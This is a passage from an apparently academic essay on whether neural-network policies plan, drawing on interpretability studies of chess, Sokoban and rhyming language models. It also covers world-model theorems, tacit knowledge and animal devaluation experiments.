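These experiments are good evidence that the network represents a future and that this representation affects its choice of move. They don't test whether the network compares that future with alternatives. Because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, and tested only the winning line, the future they found was always the chosen one. Jenner and colleagues also don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. If it does so only in complicated ones, the same network could be counterfactually deep on one move and not on the next.

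### Rival and rejected lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where it gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the network favour the first move of the other line. So in these puzzles the network represents both lines, and both affect its choice of first move.

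It is less clear that the network compares them. Its probabilities for all legal moves add up to one, so lowering one automatically raises the others. But the same is true of the planning robot's routes. The test is whether each score depends on a simulated future. If the later moves in Cruz's puzzles count as simulated, the network meets the occurrent reading in those puzzles, although they provide no evidence about moves it rejects outright.

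Cruz doesn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The head in layer 12 responds most strongly to sequences in which the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the next move goes to a different square. It seems to respond to this pattern both at the start of a line and later in it. Either a network that simulated moves or one that had learned to recognise a common tactic might well reuse one mechanism at different depths. In seven-move puzzles, a probe could still recover the seventh move with low but above-chance accuracy.

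In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) provide evidence about rejected moves. They applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They repeated the look-ahead tests on these "forgotten puzzles" and found the same pattern as in solved ones. A probe identified the third move of the winning line with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

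The network therefore represents what would follow a move it doesn't play. The earlier selection of puzzles had made this impossible to observe. The network seems to reject the move because its last layers favour safety. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, and adjusting the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered the right move in 71.7 percent of them. The network estimated a better result after the right move than after the one it chose in 97.0 percent of cases, but it makes that estimate only when someone gives it the new position.

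This resembles the simulated rat that walks to devalued food while its planner scores another option higher. The rejected future still has some influence, since in one puzzle cutting the connection from the third move to the first reduced the right move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. However, the rat had scored every plan, whereas Sandmann and colleagues looked for the future that follows the winning move but not the one that follows the safe move. If the network represents only the winning line and then overrides it with a general preference for quiet moves, it has simulated an alternative without comparing two outcomes.

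### Sokoban and extra thinking time

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents to play it using reward alone, with no model of the game and no planner to copy. Their best-known design is a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one moment to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each action, and it solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels.

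In "An Investigation of Model-Free Planning", Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and they decided to judge planning by behaviour instead of mechanism. To test whether extra time helps, they made the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a Sokoban level while it kept receiving the same picture. Its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 percent. A fixed table of responses would gain nothing from seeing the same picture again. The gain shows that further computation is useful, but it doesn't show that the network compared alternatives, because it could have been refining a single plan.

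Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network of this design to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded routes became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation before the agent's first move. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that would.

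They then altered the plans in levels built with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. By changing the activations, they marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent, or a box, towards the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box along it in 80.6 percent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random changes of similar size. The decoded plans clearly guide behaviour, but the evidence that the network evaluates them comes mainly from individual levels in which it dropped a bad route.

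In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about three quarters of the early circles disappeared when the experimenters gave the agent six steps to compute without penalty. The circles apparently give the agent more time to compute before a move it can't undo.

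They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They found no sign that it holds several plans at once or stores a value for each one. The extra time a level needed also didn't track how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

### How the Sokoban network extends a path

The same research group partly revised this picture in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that the network stores its plan in channels, each of which is a grid of activations covering the board. High activation on a square of a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing the information stored from earlier steps in 59 such channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing it in the 37 other channels reduced the rate by only 10.5 percent.

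The network builds a path in several steps:

- It activates squares next to the boxes and the targets.
- Its connections extend each path square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. They favour straight lines over turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a path that runs into them and erases it. Another path can then develop.
- Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

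Extending a path requires the network to encode where a box ends up after each push, so training on reward alone gave it part of a model of the game. To test the competition between paths, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network with similar strength, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

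This is the clearest case of a trained policy meeting the occurrent reading. The network represents where two different pushes would lead, and competition between those futures determines which it chooses. A stricter critic could object that the network never assigns either plan a value. Activation is no weaker for longer paths, even though every step reduces the reward, and shorter paths tend to win because they connect a box to its target sooner. But the competition still compares the plans, since a path that hits a wall loses because of where it leads.

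The Sokoban agent also fails the historical reading, because it learned its policy from rewards for moves it actually made. The policy robot satisfies that reading but, as far as anyone has checked, does not simulate anything.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. Language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time, so it could have waited until then. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had linked patterns of activity in the model, called features, to particular words. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

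When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself made the line end with "jaguar". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time.

So the model represents at least two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and changing these representations changes what it writes. But it could be ranking words that fit the rhyme and the subject, much as a system with learned action values ranks its moves, and composing a line only for the top-ranked word. These experiments therefore don't show that the model composes two lines and compares them, as the occurrent reading requires.

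Other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models with open weights. Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that when the rhyme features in Alibaba's Qwen3 models were changed, those with 8 to 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme. The words before the rhyme changed less than they would have if the models had been preparing for it. When the researchers kept those words but stopped interfering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had selected cases where the model rhymed successfully. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models had clearly more information about the coming rhyme at the line break than later in the line.

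Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the most direct test, Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when Jacopin left the activity alone. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the mechanism occurs, not as a refutation, and points out that Anthropic found planned words in only about half of its poems. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports weak signs of planning even in the smallest models it covers. It measures how early a coming rhyme starts to affect the words, and a model could show that effect without storing a plan at the line break.

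Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that models develop distinct features for groups of rhymes because their training text contains so much verse. It found no similar features in computer code or cooking, so its method couldn't locate a plan there even if the models had one.

### Can a single pass contain a rollout?

A rollout could happen inside Leela's network, because its layers run in sequence before the move is played. Information stored at the third move's landing square matters most around layer 10, and an attention head in layer 12 carries it to the first move's square. Playing strength also rises in the later layers. Sandmann and colleagues gave the moves the network would have played at layer 11 a rating of 1,117, compared with 2,268 for its final output.

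However, a rollout would normally predict the opponent's reply before the third move. Probes can find some information about the reply in Leela, but patching the reply's landing square has little effect when that square differs from the squares of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles. "Look-ahead" is a safer description than "rollout" until someone shows that the network derives each move from the one before it.

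Fixed depth also limits what a forward pass can simulate. Leela's network processes all 64 squares at once, so it could in principle follow several short lines in parallel. But it has 15 layers for every position, however hard, and can't continue a line that needs more layers. The Sokoban network has only nine layers of computation per action, but it keeps its partial plan and can extend it at the next step.

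A network can have a plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that affected behaviour in a Sokoban network with no recurrence, and Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in one. Guez and colleagues note that such a network could repeat a computation within one pass but couldn't save the result for the next. They also found that a network with nine different layers, each used once per action, eventually solved more medium-difficulty levels than one with three layers, each used three times per action (94 percent against 91.5 percent). Both networks kept their state between actions, so either could continue computing the same plan.

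More time doesn't always help a recurrent network. One version of the Sokoban agent, adapted for larger boards, failed on winding corridors that filled a 16 × 16 grid, however many extra steps it had. After working out how paths grow, Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend them 1.4 times as strong, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. Language models fall between the two designs, because each fixed-depth pass can use activity from earlier words, including activity that represents a rhyme chosen at the line break.

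The policy robot's network chooses each turn in one pass and carries no information over to the next turn. That pass could still include a short look-ahead, perhaps tracing two streets for a few junctions and favouring the one that gets closer to the destination. The robot would then be counterfactually deep on the occurrent reading as it approached Mill Lane, although its engineers never gave it a planner. It would still drive up to the barrier, because it would simulate any crossing with the bridge open.

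## Whether a competent policy must contain a model of alternatives

Probes and interventions show what a particular network contains. According to a 2025 theorem, any policy that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals contains information about what other actions would lead to. This is the strongest argument for applying the encoded reading to compiled policies, because it doesn't depend on finding anything in a network's activations.

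Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a similar claim in 1970 with their "good regulator theorem", arguing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that Conant and Ashby showed only that a good regulator follows a fixed rule, which can be to take the same action in every state. For example, a robot could do a perfect job on a ring road by always turning left, without having a map.

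### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by considering agents that pursue many goals. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- **The world.** It has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. There are at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- **The agent.** It has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the history so far and a goal as input and outputs one action, without randomness.
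- **The goals.** Each is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between such sequences. The depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. "Collect the parcel, go to the square, return to the depot" has a depth of three.
- **Competence.** For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would succeed 90 percent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

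The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design.

### How to recover the model

The model in question is the table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of reaching each state after each action. Suppose market stalls often block the alley off Mill Lane, so that a right turn at the corner takes a robot to the square only half the time. Engineers could recover that figure from a sufficiently capable robot as follows:

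1. They choose a state, an action and an outcome, which here are the corner, a right turn and the square.
2. They give the robot a goal with two options. It can flash its lights and then reach the square on *at most* k of its next N right turns at that corner, or it can sound its horn and then reach the square on *more than* k of them.
3. They record only whether it flashes its lights or sounds its horn.
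4. They raise k and ask again until the robot switches from the horn to the lights.
5. They divide the value of k at the switch by N, which gives an estimate of the probability.
6. They repeat this for every other combination of state, action and outcome.

The robot's first action is in effect a bet on how often the turn will work. With ten attempts and k = 4, "more than four" has a 62 percent chance of success and "at most four" has 38 percent, so a perfect agent sounds its horn. With k = 5, the odds are reversed and it flashes its lights. The engineers therefore estimate the probability as 5/10, or 0.5. Any true probability from about 0.46 to 0.54 would produce the same switch, so a more precise estimate takes more attempts.

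Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the opening signal adds one, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. The error in the estimate satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here P is the true probability that the action leads to the chosen outcome, and P̂ is the estimate. For a true probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.10 at depth 51 and at most 0.05 at depth 201. Halving this bound takes about four times the depth. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.75, the bounds at the same depths are 0.20 and 0.10.

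The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a street floods on one trip in a hundred, the error at depth 201 can be about 0.01, as large as the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard with a policy that encodes nothing about the flood. The theorem does not cover a bridge closure, because it assumes that the world's probabilities stay the same. A policy robot that satisfied every assumption would encode the town as it was in training, with the bridge open. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

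They tested the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50, and it levelled off at about 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, it never fell below 0.15, presumably because what they had learned about the world was wrong.

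However, each of these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so none was a compiled policy. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent known to have one, so the argument about compiled policies depends on the proof and on later experiments.

### Agents that care only about the next step

A second theorem concerns myopic agents, whose goals must come true right after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent's choices are not enough to bound any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. A robot that has to reach a square in one move needs to know which move is most likely to get it there, but not whether that probability is 90 percent or 2 percent.

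The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probability of reaching a given state. A myopic agent may still have a model of its world, but its success is not evidence that it has one.

### The range of goals

The first theorem does not apply to a habit that serves a single goal, even a far-sighted one. Such a habit has no input for goals, so nobody can offer it a bet. At each junction it picks one turn, which reveals almost nothing about the others.

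The policy robot is a less obvious case. Its network takes a destination as input, so it serves many goals. But each goal has a depth of one, and the theorem applies only from depth two. The robot's turns still restrict what the town could be like, because a right turn at Mill Lane can't lead away from every destination for which the robot turns right. To be sure of recovering the probabilities, the engineers would need a robot that could follow compound instructions, including the strange ones about horns and lights. If a compiled policy could follow such instructions well, the theorem would apply to it whether or not it ran any rollouts.

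The required number of goals also depends on what the policy stores. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied agents that learn action values. Their method, P-learning, keeps an agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the world until those values would be correct in it. This reverses the usual procedure, which adjusts the values to fit the world.

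A robot's values for a single goal are usually consistent with several possible worlds. Suppose the robot values a right turn at 5, and the turn might lead to place A, B or C, which are worth 2, 5 and 8. The turn could lead to B every time, or to A and C equally often, since both average 5. Now give the robot a second goal, under which the places are worth 1, 9 and 3. The turn is worth 9 for this goal if it always leads to B, and 2 if it leads to A and C equally often, so the robot's value for the turn lets us distinguish the two possibilities. Each new goal eliminates more possible worlds.

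Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where chance plays a part, the values for as many goals as there are states are enough to recover where actions lead, for almost all reward functions. Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough for almost all reward functions. This qualifies the claim that a single-goal habit needs no model, but only for habits that store values. An ordinary delivery goal can also be an exception. If the only reward is for arriving, two places equally far from the destination have the same value, so the values can't be used to tell which of them a turn leads to.

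| What the agent does well | What it stores or outputs | What an outsider is sure to recover |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | Actions | Little beyond the actions themselves |
| Every immediate goal | Actions | No limits on the probabilities (Richens and colleagues) |
| One goal, no chance involved | Action values | The whole model, for almost all reward functions (Letcher and colleagues) |
| As many goals as states, with chance | Action values | The whole model, for almost all reward functions (Letcher and colleagues) |
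| Multi-step either-or goals | Actions | The whole model, more precisely at greater depth (Richens and colleagues) |

Letcher and colleagues used agents trained without a model. One controlled a simulated arm with two joints and learned to move its fingertip to four positions. Its action values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model the researchers extracted from the agent had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal at goals such as making the joints turn at a given speed, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

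Four goals were enough for the original agent to encode how the arm moves in general, but it couldn't use that information to reach a target speed. To do that, the researchers had to extract the model from the agent and train another policy in it.

### Uneven competence and hidden facts

The first theorem's competence assumption becomes harder to meet as goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state can't keep the same failure rate at every depth, because small losses accumulate. An agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at each of 100 independent sub-goals does only about 37 percent as well as possible overall. The first theorem still holds at any fixed depth. Its bound also seems to imply that a mediocre agent with deep enough goals must contain a nearly perfect model,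 but that would require a fixed failure rate as depth increases, which agents of this kind can't maintain.

Their alternative certifies one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. This might show that a robot encodes the streets its deliveries depend on but is wrong about the rest. The published procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent against a world whose probabilities are already known.

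*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the test goals, and also covers agents that choose partly at random. Randomness can hide what an agent knows. An agent that tosses a coin between the horn and the lights succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices contain no information about the turn. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore assumes a failure rate below one half for agents that choose partly at random.

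Real agents rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents, but the goals refer to the true state of the world, with the odd result that an agent can achieve one without noticing. In the proof, the best agent makes its opening bet and then moves at random until it has made enough attempts. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the world at all. For example, a robot whose camera shows the same grey image everywhere could perform perfectly on every goal about images.

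Other results locate the information in memory. Nayebi shows that agents that see only part of their world can do well at prediction tasks only if their memory separates histories with different likely futures. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of what the agent will observe, provided they can reset the world and repeat the same situations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the input that tells the agent which task or environment it faces, so the agent has to work this out from its own experience and remember it. The policy robot's network carries nothing over from one turn to the next, so it couldn't meet these standards in a town where it had to remember a sign it had passed.

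### Which counterfactuals the model covers

"Counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the study of causation. Computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes interventional questions, about what would happen if one took an action, from counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if one had acted differently on a particular past occasion. Nayebi proves that a table of transition probabilities is enough to answer interventional questions but not, in general, counterfactual ones.

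Suppose the left and right roads are each blocked on half of all days. In one town they are always blocked on the same days, and in another exactly one of them is blocked each day. A robot turns left and finds the road blocked. A right turn would have failed too in the first town but worked in the second. The transition probabilities are identical in both towns, so a policy could be perfect at every goal in the theorem without representing whether a right turn would have worked.

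Most theories that require counterfactual depth are about choosing between future actions, which only requires knowing what each action would lead to. Corcoran and colleagues' third creature, which reconsiders its past decisions, also needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. The theorem gives no reason to think that a compiled policy encodes this, unless each action has only one possible result.

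### Information for whom?

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. If every competent policy contains a model in this sense, the encoded reading may be too easy to satisfy.

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves that the model exists in the policy, but not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. They use "policy" to mean the whole mapping from goals and histories to actions. A planner and a compiled network with the same mapping would make the same bets, so the procedure would recover the same model from both. The word "need" in the title of the published conference version, *General agents need world models*, could suggest that agents must consult such a model, which the theorem doesn't show.

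Philosophers have faced a similar problem in explaining how people know their own language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses "tacit knowledge" to mean what speakers are supposed to know about their language but can rarely put into words. Linguists can write down rules that fit what speakers say, but it is harder to show that the rules describe something in the speakers and not just a pattern in their behaviour.

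In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, enough for 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another might have learned the 20 words and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, but if the second speaker forgot what one name meant, they would lose ten sentences at once, whereas the first could lose any sentence on its own. Martin Davies developed this idea in 1987. On his account, a speaker tacitly knows what a word means only if a single causal state lies behind their understanding of all the sentences that contain it.

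### Twenty routes across one bridge

The same standard applies to routes. Suppose two devices each give directions for 20 trips, all of which cross the same bridge. The first is a table with 20 separate answers. The second is a network in which one internal value, representing whether the bridge is passable, influences every answer. While the bridge is open, the devices give the same directions.

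When the bridge closes, an engineer has to correct all 20 entries in the table separately, because each entry covers only one trip. In the network, changing one value corrects all 20 trips.

An outsider could learn from either device that the trips cross the bridge, so both contain the information on a lenient version of the encoded reading. Only the network passes Davies's test, because only its answers have a common cause. In the table, the fact about the bridge is a pattern across 20 entries, and nothing in the device depends on that pattern.

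The 20 corrections aren't quite enough to show that the value represents the bridge, because changing it might simply make the network avoid that part of town. The engineers should also check that trips that never used the bridge stay the same, including those that pass close to it. They could also retrain the network on five of the affected trips and see how the other 15 change. If all 15 change correctly, the trips probably share a state. If none do, the network is behaving like the table. A real network might correct nine of them, which would suggest that tacit knowledge comes in degrees.

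Some of the evidence from inside networks already resembles this test. When Bush and colleagues altered the Sokoban agent's stored route, the agent followed the new one over many later moves, so one state guided a series of actions. But Letcher and colleagues' method works from the agent's values and doesn't look for a shared state underlying them. They could look for one by altering the network so that its value for one goal implied a different movement of the arm, then checking whether its values for the other three goals changed to match.

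### Explicit and implicit representation

Even a shared state might be hard for a system to use. *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* (Kirsh, 2009) describes the usual distinction in psychology, where explicit knowledge is what a person can put into words. That distinction doesn't help with a robot that has no language. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) suits machines better because it defines explicitness by how much processing a system needs to get at the information. Information is explicit if the system can get at it in constant time. The numeral "13" makes a number explicit in a way that "the cube root of 2,197" doesn't, although both refer to the same number.

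By this standard, the planning robot's map explicitly represents where each turn leads, but the best turn is implicit until the robot has run its rollouts. The policy robot gets the best turn in a single pass, but where the other turns lead is at most implicit in its network, and the robot may have no procedure for extracting that information.

Some tendencies aren't represented even implicitly in Davies's sense. Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program described as thinking it should get its queen out early. That description may predict its play very well, but no part of the program contains such a rule. The tendency comes from many other things the program computes. A policy's apparent knowledge that a road is slow could be like this.

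Evans also explained why tacit knowledge does not count as belief. When a rat has been ill after eating a certain food, its resulting state only makes it avoid that food. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend, or put it out to kill pests. A belief can serve many projects, including new ones, because it can combine with whatever else the person believes and wants.

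The agent with the simulated arm is more like the rat. Its values contain enough information to reach a target speed, but the agent can use them only for the four positions it trained on. The network with the shared bridge value does better because 20 trips use that value. But if the network has no input for closures, only an engineer can change the value. The robot could read the notice and still drive up to the barrier, even though changing that one value would correct all 20 trips.

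## Behavioural tests that separate habits from planning

To test whether a rat is planning, psychologists change what it wants or what its actions bring about, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. They use these indirect tests because they can't correct a single stored value in the rat's brain. Much of the evidence that animals plan comes from such tests, but a system can pass all of them without simulating anything when it chooses.

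### Outcome devaluation in rats and children

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind of food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. In a later test, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less.

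Because the control rats had also acquired an aversion, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The lever produced no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned to stop pressing it by receiving food they now disliked. An animal acting purely from habit could learn that way too.

The amount of training can change the result. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1982 experiment by Adams in which rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after devaluation. Rats that had earned it with 500 presses pressed as much as rats whose food had kept its value.

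Having a choice during training can matter as well as the amount of practice. Klossek and colleagues had 42 children aged three and four touch pictures of butterflies to play cartoon clips, with a different cartoon series for each butterfly. Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial and could choose, while the others saw one at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips from each series. The experimenters then made one series dull by showing its clips five times over, and gave the children a minute with both butterflies and no clips. The children who had trained with a choice preferred the butterfly that went with the other series. Making one series dull made no difference to the children who had trained with one butterfly at a time.

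An animal that fails the test may still have some idea of what its action leads to. Adams suggested that after long training a rat expects something pleasant from the lever but no longer expects a particular taste, so an aversion to that taste would not reduce its pressing. The rat's prediction would be too general for the test to detect.

An animal can also fail such a test because its preferences are out of date. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Straight after the session, some rats had an injection that made them ill. Others had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second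 action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test performed the first action less.

Balleine and colleagues think devaluing the sugar affects a rat's earlier action only after the rat tastes the sugar again and finds it disgusting. If so, a rat that plans could fail the test by predicting the sugar correctly but still scoring it by its old preference, as the planning robot would if nobody told it about a cancelled order. Friston and colleagues' simulated rat, which kept scoring its plans as it walked to the devalued food, also fails despite planning. Balleine and colleagues attribute the change in the second action to a more direct effect of the devalued reward on whatever an animal does just before getting it, so an animal could pass the test on that action without planning.

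### Actions that stop making a difference

Devaluation changes how much an animal wants an outcome. Contingency degradation changes whether its action makes the outcome any more likely. The usual measure is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{action}) - P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{no action})$$

In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Lynn Hammond, rats had a 5 percent chance of a reward in each second when they pressed a lever and no chance when they didn't, so ΔP was 0.05. Hammond then added a 5 percent chance of a reward in seconds without a press, which reduced ΔP to zero. Presses were followed by a reward as often as before, but pressing no longer made a reward more likely, and the rats pressed less.

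A rule that only strengthens rewarded actions would have kept the rats pressing. But if a learner stores one value for pressing and another for not pressing, the two values would eventually become equal. Rats in these experiments usually spend some time under the new arrangement, so they can revise stored values through experience. Degradation is therefore weaker evidence of prediction than devaluation, in which the animal cannot try the action and see what it now leads to.

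In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used the two tests as criteria for intentional action. On their account, an intentional action depends on a belief that it will cause an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Sensitivity to contingency is evidence for the belief, and sensitivity to devaluation is evidence for the desire. They wanted such criteria because behaviour can look purposeful when it isn't, as when chicks run towards food. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept chasing a food bowl that retreated twice as fast as they ran towards it and came to them if they walked away.

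Beliefs and desires can be standing states, so these criteria don't require the animal to picture an outcome as it acts. A compiled policy may also meet them more easily than Heyes and Dickinson intended. If the engineers trained the policy robot on cancelled orders, as they could train it on closed roads, it would stay in the depot when a customer in a new street cancelled. But it might only have learned another habit, staying put when the cancellation signal is on, so here too a convincing test needs a change that training left out. For the rats, a food turning disgusting after they had learned to work for it was presumably such a change.

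### The two-step task

Devaluation spoils a reward, so experimenters can't easily repeat it hundreds of times with the same person. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests for planning on every trial. Each trial has two choices. The first is between options A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue one 30 percent of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, which pay money with probabilities that drift slowly during the experiment.

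Trials with a rare transition distinguish habits from planning. Suppose a player thinks both screens are worth 0.5. The player chooses A, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition and wins, which raises the value of the blue screen to 0.6. A habit learner is now more likely to repeat A, because A came before a win. A planner calculates that A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, while B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, and switches to B.

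| What happened on the last trial | Habit learner's first choice | Planner's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

The 17 people in the experiment, who each played about 200 trials, used both habit and planning. Wins made them more likely to repeat a choice, but the kind of transition also affected what they chose. The best-fitting model combined the two methods, with a median weight of 39 percent on planning and 61 percent on habit. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area associated with learning from reward, also reflected both methods, in proportions that matched people's choices. Daw and colleagues had expected it to reflect habit learning alone.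 The result suggests that habit and planning are less separate than the usual picture of competing systems implies.

A low planning score in this task doesn't mean someone can't plan, because a person who notices that planning doesn't improve their results has little reason to make the effort. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a planner, which won on 55.7 percent of trials, and a habit learner, which won on 55.8 percent. Neither did significantly better than a player that made its first choice at random. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no gain in accuracy from planning.

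### Habits that produce the planner's pattern

Researchers who want animals to plan in this task need to make planning worthwhile. Akam and colleagues studied a simpler version, in which the common transition happens 80 percent of the time and there is no second choice. One screen gives a reward on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these probabilities occasionally swap. The planner got a reward 64.9 percent of the time and the simple habit learner 59.4 percent.

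The simple habit learner now also showed the planner's pattern. When it strongly preferred one option, that option was usually the better one, and choosing it made wins after common transitions and losses after rare transitions more frequent. The learner tended to repeat its choice after these trials because it already preferred that option, and the transition had no effect on what it learned. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a statistical correction removes this false signal. The effect was so small in the original task that they don't think it undermines the earlier results with people.

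No such correction can tell the next two players apart from a planner, because they do respond to where they won. The first treats its last result as a cue. If it won on the pink screen, it chooses A, and if it won on the blue screen, it chooses B. After a loss it does the opposite. It learns this rule by trial and error and then keeps using it, even when the better screen changes. Akam and colleagues describe the rule as a fixed stimulus-response habit, yet it produces the planner's pattern from one trial to the next. Looking at earlier trials distinguishes the two, because this player's choice depends only on the most recent trial, while a planner's also depends on older ones.

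The second player tracks which screen is currently better. If it starts undecided, a win on the pink screen makes it 80 percent sure that pink is better, and a second win there makes it about 94 percent sure, ignoring the small chance of a swap in between. When it thinks pink is better, it usually chooses A. It never works out where A leads, because its policy already links "pink is better" to "choose A". Its choices closely resemble a planner's even over many trials, and it wins about as often. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a precise model of each to the choices, but this works only if the experimenter thinks to include the right model.

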